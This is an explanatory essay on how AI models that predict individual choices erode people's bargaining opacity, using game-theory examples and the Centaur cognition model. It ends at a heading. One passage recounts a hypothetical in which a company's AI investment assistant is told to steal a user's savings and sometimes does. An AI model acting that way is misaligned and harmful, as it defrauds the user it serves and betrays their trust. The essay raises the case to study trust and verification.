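# AI Prediction of Individual Human Choices and the Loss of Strategic Opacity

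## What strategic opacity is and how prediction of a choice is measured

Suppose a buyer would pay at most £330,000 for a flat, a limit economists call the buyer's willingness to pay. The seller would accept as little as £300,000. Any price between those figures leaves both better off than no sale, so the price they settle on depends largely on what each can guess about the other. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit may accept £310,000 rather than risk losing the sale, while one who knows it can hold out for £329,000.

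Sellers have always tried to guess the most a buyer would pay, mostly from talk, which is poor evidence because both sides have a reason to mislead. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models the usual remedy, which is to watch what people do. An owner who values a house highly can show it by holding out, since an owner who valued it less would lose more by the delay. This evidence is slow to get, and the delay hurts both sides. AI systems that predict a particular person's choices offer a quicker guess and may not need the buyer's cooperation. How much this matters depends on how accurate the guess is for one person and on what the other party can do with it.

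Strategic opacity is the degree to which others cannot predict a person's choice when predicting it would change how they act. A house buyer's top price is an example, because a seller who knew it would bargain differently. Whether the buyer will want tea or coffee at the viewing may be just as hard to guess, but it doesn't count because knowing it wouldn't affect the bargaining. Opacity also depends on who is predicting. The buyer's spouse may know the top price to the nearest thousand while the seller has no idea. A person is readable to another party when that party can predict the person's choices well enough to act on the prediction.

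In game theory, *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) makes a related distinction between opaque and translucent players. A player is opaque if switching strategy has no effect on what the others play, and translucent if the others may notice the switch, as when someone about to betray a partner looks guilty. Capraro and Halpern use translucency to explain why people cooperate, which suggests that being readable is not always bad for the person read. Their players reveal their intentions by switching, whereas an AI model can predict a choice long before the person makes it, from data collected years earlier.

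Opacity overlaps with privacy but is a different thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* finds no single definition of privacy, though one influential line of thought treats it as control over information about oneself. On that reading a person can lose privacy and stay opaque. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer and a seller who each know everything about the other. The seller knows that the buyer would really pay $20,000 for a house, and the buyer still declares a firm resolve not to go above $16,000. All the facts are on the table and the seller still has to guess what the buyer will do. (Schelling wonders whether the buyer knows either.)

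Mühlhoff (2021) points out in *Predictive privacy* that a model trained on many other people's data can estimate information that a person never disclosed, and would extend the idea of privacy to cover such cases. Strategic opacity is narrower because it covers only choices that someone else would act on, not attributes such as health or sexuality.

Opacity also does not require secrecy, which is deliberate concealment. A buyer who has not yet decided on a price limit has nothing to conceal but is still hard to predict. A buyer who carefully guards a limit can still reveal it through habit.

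In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories showed how much people's habits reveal about their next choice. Each built a machine to play matching pennies against colleagues. Both sides secretly choose heads or tails, and one side wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Anyone who chooses at random breaks even in the long run, but people don't choose at random. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both machines in software from the original papers. Shannon's simpler machine sorted the human's play into eight situations, according to whether the human had won the play before last, had then repeated or changed the choice, and had won the last play. For each situation it stored what the human had done on the last two occasions. If the human had done the same thing both times,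 the machine predicted they would do it again; if not, it played at random. This took 16 bits of memory, two for each situation. According to the South China Morning Post's review of a book by William Poundstone, the machine beat everyone who played it. It also beat Hagelbarger's larger machine by about 55 to 45. Hagelbarger gave a commercial motive in the abstract of his 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*. A telephone company serves huge numbers of people whose needs keep changing, and wants machines that adjust. More recently, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game*, report a program that beat 90% of their volunteers.

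### Where predictions come from

The Bell Labs machines had no information about their opponents beyond a few recent moves. Current systems use much more, mainly from experiments, self-reports and behaviour logs.

Psychologists have recorded people's choices in thousands of experiments, such as gambles, games and memory tasks. A language model further trained on many of these records is called a foundation model of cognition. Most of these choices come from people other than the one whose choice the model is predicting.

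Self-reports are what a person says in an interview or a questionnaire. Researchers can include them in a language model's prompt and ask it to answer as that person would, which makes the model a digital twin. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews and surveys from 1,052 American adults. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Self-reports are about the person being predicted, but people may describe themselves wrongly or not know what they would do.

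Behaviour logs record what people actually clicked, bought or traded, usually in one narrow setting. Recommender systems use these logs to rank items in an online shop or a video feed. Mühlhoff describes how some American retailers tried to identify pregnant customers from their shopping. They searched the earlier records of customers who later bought baby products for early signs of pregnancy, then looked for the same signs in other customers' purchases.

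### How to score a prediction

A fair test needs held-out choices, meaning choices that researchers keep out of both the model's training data and its input. Otherwise, the model could reproduce the answer instead of predicting it. Experimenters also often prefer incentivised choices, which change how much money the participant takes home, because someone who says "I would pay £330,000" in a survey doesn't have to pay it.

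Suppose a developer is selling five identical flats to five buyers. Each buyer has privately told a researcher the most they would pay, choosing from eleven amounts between £300,000 and £400,000 in steps of £10,000. The figures are invented.

| Buyer | Top price | Same buyer, two weeks later | Same guess for everyone | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £320,000 | £320,000 | £330,000 | £330,000 |
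| 2 | £330,000 | £330,000 | £330,000 | £340,000 |
| 3 | £330,000 | £330,000 | £330,000 | £340,000 |
| 4 | £330,000 | £340,000 | £330,000 | £340,000 |
| 5 | £350,000 | £350,000 | £330,000 | £360,000 |
| **Exact matches** | | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| **Closeness score** | | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| **Correlation across people** | | 0.92 | none | 1.00 |

The simplest form of raw accuracy is the share of predictions that exactly match the buyers' answers. The model scores zero. The modal baseline, which guesses the most common answer, £330,000, for everyone, scores 60%. It uses no information about individual buyers, so a score of 60% on this question is no evidence that a model can tell one buyer from another.

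Many studies give partial credit for near misses instead. Peng and colleagues compute accuracy as one minus the ratio of the average error to the range of possible answers, so predicting 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. This formula is so generous that the model in the table scores 90% although every prediction is wrong, and picking one of the eleven options at random would score about 69% on average. In Peng and colleagues' own data, random answers scored 0.629. An accuracy figure in the seventies can therefore mean very different things under different formulas.

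Correlation across people measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model scores a perfect 1.00 even though it places every buyer £10,000 too high, because it gets their order and the distances between them right. Correlation and accuracy can also differ in real data. On one question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found that giving a model full personal records instead of only demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

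Which score matters depends on what the other party wants to do. A developer who asked each buyer for the model's predicted price would sell no flats, while one who asked everyone for £330,000 would sell four. But if the first developer noticed from a few failed sales that the predictions were £10,000 too high, and subtracted that amount, all five buyers would pay their exact limit. A constant error is easy to correct once someone has a few real outcomes to compare with the predictions, so a strong correlation is a warning even when raw accuracy is very poor.

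The word "correlation" is also ambiguous. It can mean a correlation across people or one across a single person's answers to many questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls the second a participant-profile correlation. If the buyers were asked what they would pay for a flat, a parking space and a doormat, they would all price them in that order, so a model with no personal information would score close to 1 for each buyer. Only the correlation across people shows how well a model predicts who would pay more than whom.

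Retest agreement, the table's third column, is how often people repeat their own answer when asked again. Four of the five buyers did, so it is 80%. Studies often divide a model's accuracy by this figure, which is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to predict a person better than that person's own second answer does. But the ratio can make a model seem better at predicting individuals than it is. On the closeness score, making the same guess for everyone reaches 96% of the buyers' own consistency. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar result for Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins. A language model scored 72.65, which is 89.0% of the retest figure of 81.63, while answering each question with that question's average answer scored 75.56, or 92.6%.

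A model can predict a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so retest agreement is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If a buyer says £330,000 eight times in ten and £340,000 the other two, at random, two of the buyer's answers agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts £330,000 is right 80% of the time. Statisticians can correct a correlation for this random variation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This correction raised Park and colleagues' figure from 0.64 to 0.74 on one set of survey questions. The corrected number is useful for judging how well a model captures someone's stable views, but the uncorrected number is the right one for a seller, who has to deal with the answer the buyer gives today, including any random variation.

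### The average person, a type of person and this person

Most of these measures help distinguish predictions about the average person, a type of person and a particular individual. The modal baseline predicts what the average person would choose. A model that uses age, sex, income, region or party predicts the same choice for everyone who shares those traits. Predicting an individual's choice requires correctly predicting how that person differs from others of the same type.

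The gaps between these benchmarks can be very uneven. Park and colleagues tested 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing scored 35%, the modal baseline scored 59.3%, and participants who retook the survey matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer therefore covers more than half the distance from chance to self-consistency, so evidence that a model can predict individuals has to come from the remaining 20 points. A language model given only demographics scored 60.4%, barely above the modal baseline. With interviews and surveys, it scored 72.8%.

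Another check compares each simulation's answers with those of a simulation built without personal information. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations built from demographic data matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the actual person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations built from interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. This check seems a better test of individual prediction than average error, which *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found could be low even when a model stayed close to what is typical of the population.

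Even a good model of one person usually gives only the probability of a choice. Mühlhoff calls the step from that probability to treating the person as a settled case the "prediction gap", and regards it as a bet on an individual based on knowledge of a group. Researchers can score the probabilities directly, for instance with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens, and a 90% forecast scores 0.81 if it doesn't. Higher scores are worse, so the measure penalises false confidence, which a count of correct answers ignores.

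The three levels carry different risks for the person being predicted. A developer who asked every buyer for £330,000 would charge buyers 2, 3 and 4 their exact limit without knowing anything about them, because that is the common limit, so withholding their personal data would not help them. Buyer 5 is willing to pay £20,000 more, but the developer could learn this only from information about buyer 5 or about people who closely resemble buyer 5.

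## What theory says a predictable person loses and gains

How much a predictable person loses depends on both the game and the accuracy of the prediction. A few small models illustrate this with arithmetic that anyone can check. Numbers without a named source are made up.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies, the game that Hagelbarger and Shannon built their machines to play, is about the worst case for a predictable person. If the stake is one unit a round, a predictor who guesses the other player's choice correctly with probability p gains an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, units a round. That is 0.10 units at 55% accuracy, 0.40 at 70%, and 1 at 100%. The other player loses the same amount, so they lose on average whenever p is above one half.

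The defence is to toss a coin and play whatever comes up. The predictor is then right half the time and 2p − 1 is zero. More data and computing power won't change that unless they let the predictor foresee how the coin will land. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice playing rock-paper-scissors against a robot that Bob has sent to play for him. Knowing that the robot picks each move with probability one third doesn't help Alice, but she wins every time if she can predict what its random number generator will produce.

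The coin should be a real one. To judge by Shannon's machine, choosing "at random" in one's head is a poor substitute.

The player loses nothing by tossing a coin here because they don't care about heads or tails as such, but in most choices people prefer one option. Suppose the player also gets a bonus of 0.4 for every round in which they play heads, whoever wins. If nobody were trying to predict them, they would always play heads and collect the full 0.4. Against a good predictor they do better to toss the coin, which gives up half the bonus, or 0.2 a round. If the bonus were above 2, they would do better to play heads every time, even though they would lose the bet. So in most real choices, staying unpredictable means sometimes acting against one's own preferences.

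### Splitting a sum of ten

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, here 10. The responder can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. The responder's acceptance threshold is the smallest offer they will take. In this example, the threshold is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, offers must be whole numbers, and only the money each side takes home counts.

A proposer who knows nothing about the responder should offer 4, which is always accepted and leaves the proposer 6. Offering 3 would leave 7 but be accepted only three times in four, for an average of 5.25, and lower offers average even less. The responder therefore gets 4 whatever their threshold, so someone who would have accepted 1 benefits from the proposer's uncertainty.

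A proposer who can predict responders perfectly no longer has to fear rejection. The proposer offers each responder exactly the minimum they will accept, so the average split goes from 6 for the proposer and 4 for the responder to 7.5 and 2.5.

Now suppose the prediction is right 70% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three thresholds. If the prediction is 1, offering 1 succeeds 70% of the time and earns the proposer 6.3 on average, while offering 2 succeeds 80% of the time and earns 6.4, so the proposer should offer 2. For predictions of 2, 3 and 4, the same calculation gives a best offer equal to the prediction.

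| | No prediction | 70% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder with threshold 1 gets | 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Responder with threshold 2 gets | 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Responder with threshold 3 gets | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Responder with threshold 4 gets | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| **Average responder** | 4 | 2.475 | 2.5 |
| **Average proposer** | 6 | 6.275 | 7.5 |
| **Deals that fail** | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

The proposer gains only 0.275 from this mediocre prediction, compared with 1.5 from perfect prediction. The responder loses 1.525, slightly more than under perfect prediction. Most of that loss benefits nobody, because one deal in eight now fails and the whole 10 is lost.

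Less accurate predictions can harm the responder with almost no gain to the proposer. With four possible thresholds, blind guessing is right 25% of the time, but a proposer should ignore the prediction and keep offering 4 until its accuracy passes four sevenths, about 57%. Just above that point, the proposer does better by offering 3 unless the prediction is 4. This raises the proposer's average payoff barely above 6 and cuts the responder's from 4 to about 2.9.

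Losses differ between responders, which the averages don't show. Under perfect prediction, a responder with a threshold of 4 loses nothing, while one with a threshold of 1 loses three quarters of their money. With 70% accuracy, the responder with a threshold of 4 loses too. Three times in ten, the proposer underestimates their threshold and offers too little, so they refuse and get nothing. The responder with a threshold of 1 does better than under perfect prediction, because the proposer's errors and safety margins all raise the offer.

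Counting only money exaggerates the harm from failed deals. People who turn down 3 out of 10 presumably value refusing more than the 3. If we treat each responder's threshold as the value of refusing and count only what the responder gets above it, the average gain is 1.5 with no prediction, 0.425 with the 70% prediction and zero with the perfect one. By this measure, better prediction is clearly worse for responders, though they lose more than 70% of their average gain even when prediction is imperfect.

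A responder could use randomness here as well. Someone who would really accept 1 could roll a four-sided die and refuse any offer below the number rolled. A proposer who can't foresee the roll is in the same position as one with no prediction, and should offer 4. But if the proposer offers 3 and the responder rolls a 4, the responder has to turn down an offer they would otherwise accept. A proposer who doubts that they would do so will offer less. The die therefore helps only people who can commit to obeying it, and anyone who can do that has a better option, described below.

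### Setting prices

In both games so far, prediction could only hurt the person being predicted, but that isn't true of pricing. Suppose people's values for a product are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the product costs nothing to make. Consumer surplus is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price, averaged here over everyone, including people who don't buy. A seller who must set a single price maximizes profit by charging 0.5. Half of the people buy, so profit is 0.25 per person and consumer surplus is 0.125.

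| What the seller knows about each buyer's value | Prices | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Which half it is in | 0.25, 0.5 | 75% | 0.156 | 0.3125 |
| Which third | 0.167, 0.333, 0.667 | 83% | 0.125 | 0.361 |
| Which quarter | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.102 | 0.391 |
| The exact value | The buyer's value | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

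A seller who learns which half a buyer is in makes nobody worse off. Buyers in the upper half still pay 0.5, and some buyers in the lower half now get a price they can accept. If the seller learns the quarter instead, it charges the top group 0.75, and those buyers lose more than poorer or less keen buyers gain. With n equal groups, consumer surplus is (4n − 3)/(8n²). Buyers as a whole gain with two groups, break even with three and lose with four or more, while profit rises with each added group.

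Rough prediction hurt responders in the ultimatum game and helps buyers here because of what happened without it. The proposer's offer of 4 already suited every responder, so information could only bring offers down. The single price of 0.5 shut out half the buyers, and information can bring some of them back in. (The seller's information in this model is also never wrong, which flatters it.)

Equal slices are only one way to group buyers. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) considered every possible grouping when there is one seller. They proved that any combination of profit and consumer surplus is possible with some grouping, as long as it meets three conditions. Consumer surplus can't be below zero, because buyers won't accept a loss. Profit can't be below what a single price earns, because the seller can always ignore the information. And the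 two together can't exceed the total value of the product to buyers. In the model above, consumer surplus could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.25, which is double what buyers get from a single price.

The grouping that is best for buyers is rather clever. Bergemann and colleagues work an example in which buyers value the product at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 in equal numbers. Scaled to 75 buyers, it looks like this:

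| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Value 5 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Group B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With a single price, the seller charges 3, sells to 45 people and earns 135. In Group A, the seller earns 27 either by charging 1 and selling to everyone or by charging 3 and selling to nine people. Group B has a similar tie between 2 and 3. If the seller chooses the lower price in each tie, all 75 people buy, profit stays at 135 and total consumer surplus doubles from 45 to 90. But other groupings create ties that the seller can break against the buyers, which keeps profit at 135 and leaves no consumer surplus.

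So it matters a great deal who groups the buyers. A seller who can choose would want to know every buyer's exact value. Bergemann and colleagues instead imagine an internet company that holds the data and releases it to sellers in whatever form is best for consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. Even then, individual buyers would have a reason to hide how much they value the product. Of the 15 people who value it at 5, three pay 1, eight pay 2 and four pay 3, purely by chance. Any of them who could pass for a buyer with a value of 1 would be sure of the lowest price. The theorem establishes only what is possible, and finding out where real personalised prices fall requires measurement.

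### When it pays to be readable

The responders and buyers in these models can't change their thresholds or values. Being readable can be an advantage if a person can choose what the predictor will find. In the earlier split of 10, a responder who can fix their own threshold before a perfect predictor reads it sets it at 9. The proposer sees that any lower offer will fail and offers 9, because keeping 1 is better than keeping nothing. When responders couldn't choose their thresholds, they averaged 2.5 against the same perfect prediction.

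Schelling's house buyer, who would pay up to $20,000, can do much the same by making an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller has little choice but to lower the price. The bet works only if the seller can find out about it.

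Threats often have to be credible without a contract to enforce them, and the economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make them so. Frank's example is a man with a $200 briefcase who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over its theft. A thief who expects him to act on that calculation will almost certainly steal the briefcase. It is probably safe if the thief can see that the man would be furious enough to prosecute anyway. Frank thought that people often can see this, because feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake.

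The predictor can even end up worse off. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a game in which one player would normally earn 2 and the other 1. If the first player can foresee the second's move, the second can safely switch to a move that would otherwise be a mistake, because the first will adjust to it. The predictor then earns 1 and the predicted player earns 2. This can happen even if prediction uses no resources and is optional.

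Promises need to be readable for the same reason threats do. In the same paper, Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If the assistant behaves, it makes $50,000 for Alice and Bobble to share equally. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble gets all $150,000. Alice can't tell whether it will steal, so she keeps her money in the bank and both miss out. Then Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do.

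Bobble still cheats sometimes. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and then Bobble would be tempted to cheat. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing plans, Alice checks five times in six and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off and Bobble $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, leaving aside some games with tied payoffs, cheap enough prediction creates an outcome that is better for both sides whenever distrust of the predictable one is the only obstacle to cooperation.

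However, Alice needs to know what Bob's robot will actually do, and predictions about people usually give only odds. In an example from the 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which earns her $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her the whole sum if it steals. Lending makes her money on average if the robot cooperates more than 83.3% of the time (100/120). If Alice can see only the odds, Bob has a strong incentive to set them at that figure, where she gains nothing by lending. She then can't recover the cost of studying the robot, so she neither studies it nor lends.

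The same paper's remedy is to give Alice a safer but less profitable loan as an alternative. Bob then has to set the robot to cooperate about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to the safer loan and Bob will earn less. At 88%, Alice makes enough to pay for the analysis.

Cooperation doesn't always need accurate prediction. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, describe two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Normally both would sue. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and there is a small probability ε that the plan leaks in time for the other firm to sue as well. If pε is greater than r, neither sues. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 50, a leak probability of just over 2% is enough. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on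 each other. The result depends on each side believing that the other would find out in time and retaliate. Capraro and Halpern's translucent players cooperate because of a similar belief.

The philosopher David Gauthier made a related case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), about people whose dispositions others can judge better than chance but not with certainty. Some of them cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate in return, and the rest exploit anyone they can. Being recognisably trustworthy benefits a person much more when many others are trustworthy too. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each side, mutual defection 1, exploiting a cooperator 3 and being exploited 0. If half the population are conditional cooperators, they do better than the exploiters as long as they recognise one another more than three times as often as an exploiter fools them. If only a tenth are,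 they have to recognise one another more than eleven times as often.

### What decides who gains

Whether a predictable person loses or gains depends mostly on how far their interests conflict with the predictor's. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, one side's gain is the other's loss, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that the ability to predict can never hurt the predictor or help the person predicted. In a trust game, both sides want the deal to happen, and prediction can help both. Most bargains are somewhere in between. The flat buyer and seller, for example, both want a sale but disagree about the price.

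Even when two people have shared interests, both can lose if one can predict the other, because their cooperation may depend on a secret. In another example from the same paper, two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. The first would then keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. The second would have to guess among 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess means jail, so the partnership is safe. If the second could predict the password, they would take the money, and the first, foreseeing this, would never agree to the partnership.

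Timing matters too. A seller who sets a price after learning a buyer's limit can take nearly everything. A buyer who can fix that limit first, in plain view, leaves the seller to make the best of it. The same is true in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver who can tell that the other has resolved to go straight has to swerve. (In Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing in the face of a predictor, the predictor follows a fixed rule and has nothing to win or lose.)

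Finally, it matters whether only one side can read the other. The flat seller who knows the buyer's limit can take nearly all the gain, and a buyer who knows that the seller would accept £300,000 can likewise refuse to pay more than £301,000. If each knows the other's limit, neither has the advantage, as with Schelling's fully informed pair. The ability to read each other also supports cooperation between Halpern and Pass's firms, since each holds back for fear of what the other might learn.

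These features are only a guide. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is computationally hard to decide whether prediction makes possible an outcome at least as good for both sides, so a simple test that works for every game is unlikely.

### Telling people the prediction

A person who hears a prediction before choosing can do something else. The philosopher Michael Scriven builds on this in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), with an argument about "contrapredictive" people, who care more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option they end up with. Such a person could choose at random among n options, leaving the predictor a one-in-n chance of being right. But they can do better by working out the prediction and then defying it.

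In the proof, the predictor's information implies that the person will choose A. The person has the same information and enough time to reason from it, so they can tell that the predictor expects A. They choose B, which makes the prediction false. The information therefore leads either to a false prediction or to none.

Nobody has to announce the prediction for this to work. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses a driver collision cover because of a terrible record. The driver infers what the insurer expects, takes more care and proves the insurer wrong. A personalised price can also reveal a prediction. An asking price of £329,000 strongly hints at what the seller thinks is the most the buyer will pay.

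Scriven's condition is that surprising the predictor must be worth more to the person than the difference between their best and worst options. This condition is easy to meet when the predictor is greedy. A buyer with a limit of £330,000 gives up only £1,000 by walking away from a price of £329,000, so a mild dislike of being predicted would be enough. At £315,000, the buyer would give up £15,000 by walking away, and would probably accept the price despite that dislike.

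Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will work out, and the person has to do the same for the predictor, so each makes the other's task longer. For any given person there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and for any given predictor there could be a person with enough to defy it, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the person never learns what to avoid. This seems a fatal objection to Scriven's claim that some choices are unpredictable in principle. It doesn't apply when someone reveals the prediction to the person, deliberately or not, because the person then has nothing to calculate. But few people could rerun a large AI model on their own data before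 answering an offer, so Scriven's strategy mostly wouldn't work against a prediction that stays secret.

In 1954, eleven years before Scriven's paper, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster can still be right when people do hear the prediction, by allowing for their reaction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. The forecast, from 0 to 1, runs along the bottom of a square, and the outcome it would cause runs up the side. A correct forecast is a point on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, at what mathematicians call a fixed point.

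For example, suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses half a point for every point a published forecast is above 50%, because some supporters decide they don't need to vote. If a forecast of 60% were published, the candidate would get only 55%, but a published forecast of 56.7% would turn out to be correct.

Even if that number exists, a forecaster might never find it. Grunberg and Modigliani model a market in which suppliers react to a price forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know every equation in that model, including how far suppliers believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a correct forecast may not exist, even when the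 economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

The proof also works much better for crowds than for individuals, because it requires an unbroken line. Thousands of voters who switch their choices at different points produce a fairly smooth overall reaction. A single contrapredictive person with two options refuses when told "you will accept" and accepts when told "you will refuse". Stating a probability may not help either. If the person refuses whenever the stated chance of acceptance is above 50% and accepts otherwise, the line jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

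Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids the problem caused by the jump by letting the forecaster randomise as well. Perdomo counts forecasts as valid if they match outcomes on average, including within chosen groups of people and ranges of forecasts. He proves that an algorithm can always find such forecasts efficiently by publishing forecasts and observing the reactions.

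But valid forecasts can be useless. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is right, but switching at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average. Those forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for every toss of a fair coin. Announcing 0% would have scored 0.01, because the announcement would have lowered the probability to 1%. Perdomo's method also gives a forecast of about 50% for the contrapredictive person, which is correct on average but useless to anyone playing matching pennies against them.

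## Models trained on many psychology experiments

Whether a predictor can profit in games like these depends on its accuracy, and the broadest test of accuracy so far comes from laboratory psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on millions of choices people made in experiments. Given the record of a participant's session so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice. It is the best-known foundation model of cognition, and most later work either builds on it or criticizes it.

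### How Centaur works

The training data come from Psych-101, which the same team assembled from 160 experiments with public data. It covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The team rewrote each participant's session as plain text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice and its outcome. In many experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines and learn from the payouts which one is better. In others, they memorise words, sort objects into categories or pick between gambles.

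The preprint *Centaur* (2024) includes part of one session, in which a participant plays a series of short games with two machines, A and C. The experimenter dictates the first four presses of each game, and the participant chooses the rest. In the ninth game, the dictated presses give 54 and 46 points on C, and 14 and 15 on A. The participant then chooses A for 20 points, C for 44, A for 16 and C for 46. The text ends at "You press", and the model has to fill in the next letter.

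The payouts clearly favour C. But the participant has been alternating, which points to A, and in both previous games they used their one free press on the machine that had paid less. Centaur's input includes the whole session, so its prediction can reflect this person's habits as well as what people generally do.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They froze these and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They then trained the model on a single pass through Psych-101. At each human choice, the model gave a probability to every possible response, and training adjusted the new parameters to make the person's actual response more probable. Mistakes on the rest of the text didn't count, so the model learned to predict choices rather than the experiments'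 instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Using Centaur to predict a person's choices would therefore require a nearly complete record of what they had seen and done in the same task. Psychologists have this record because they designed the task, but someone selling a flat may have only a few emails and offers. Psych-101 also leaves out most information about participants, such as age, income or personality, so Centaur learns about an individual only from their earlier choices in that session.

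### How well it predicts

Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and tested Centaur on their choices. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. These scores are easier to read when converted back into probabilities. A score of 0.44, for example, means that the model typically gave 64% to the choice the person made. (This is a geometric mean, and it is not the share of predictions that were right.)

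| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% (0.44) | 56% (0.58) | 57% (0.56) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% (0.51) | 53% (0.63) | 54% (0.61) |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine | 66% (0.42) | 54% (0.62) | 38% (0.98) |
| Logical reasoning | 19% (1.65) | 15% (1.92) | none |

The specialised models in the last column are the ones psychologists normally use for each kind of task. One example is prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and odds. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The average gain was modest, from 57% to 64%. This is an effect size of 0.18 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small.

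The other rows test Centaur on tasks that differ from those in its training data. In one training experiment, participants fly spaceships to distant planets in search of treasure. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version with magic carpets instead, and it still predicted choices better than the other models. On the three-machine task, the specialised model, whose settings came from a two-machine task, did little better than guessing among three options. The last row, on logical reasoning, is furthest from the training data, because Psych-101 has no such problems. Centaur still improved on Llama, though neither model gave the person's answer much probability.

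*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that these comparisons put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Researchers usually fit such a model to each participant separately, then test it on that participant's remaining choices. Here each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adjust to each person as the session went on. Someone with a long record of a single opponent's moves might get some of the benefit of that adjustment by fitting a much simpler model to the record.

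In a test closer to strategic use, Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the observer's role in an experiment where people watch others play four economic games and try to predict their moves. Centaur was right 64% of the time for human players, but only 35% of the time for an artificial player with matched statistics. The human observers had also predicted human players better than the artificial one. Binz argued in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must therefore have learned something important about human thinking in particular.

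Centaur's uncertainty also matched people's hesitation. When it spread its probability over several options, participants tended to take longer to choose.

### Which criticisms matter to an opponent

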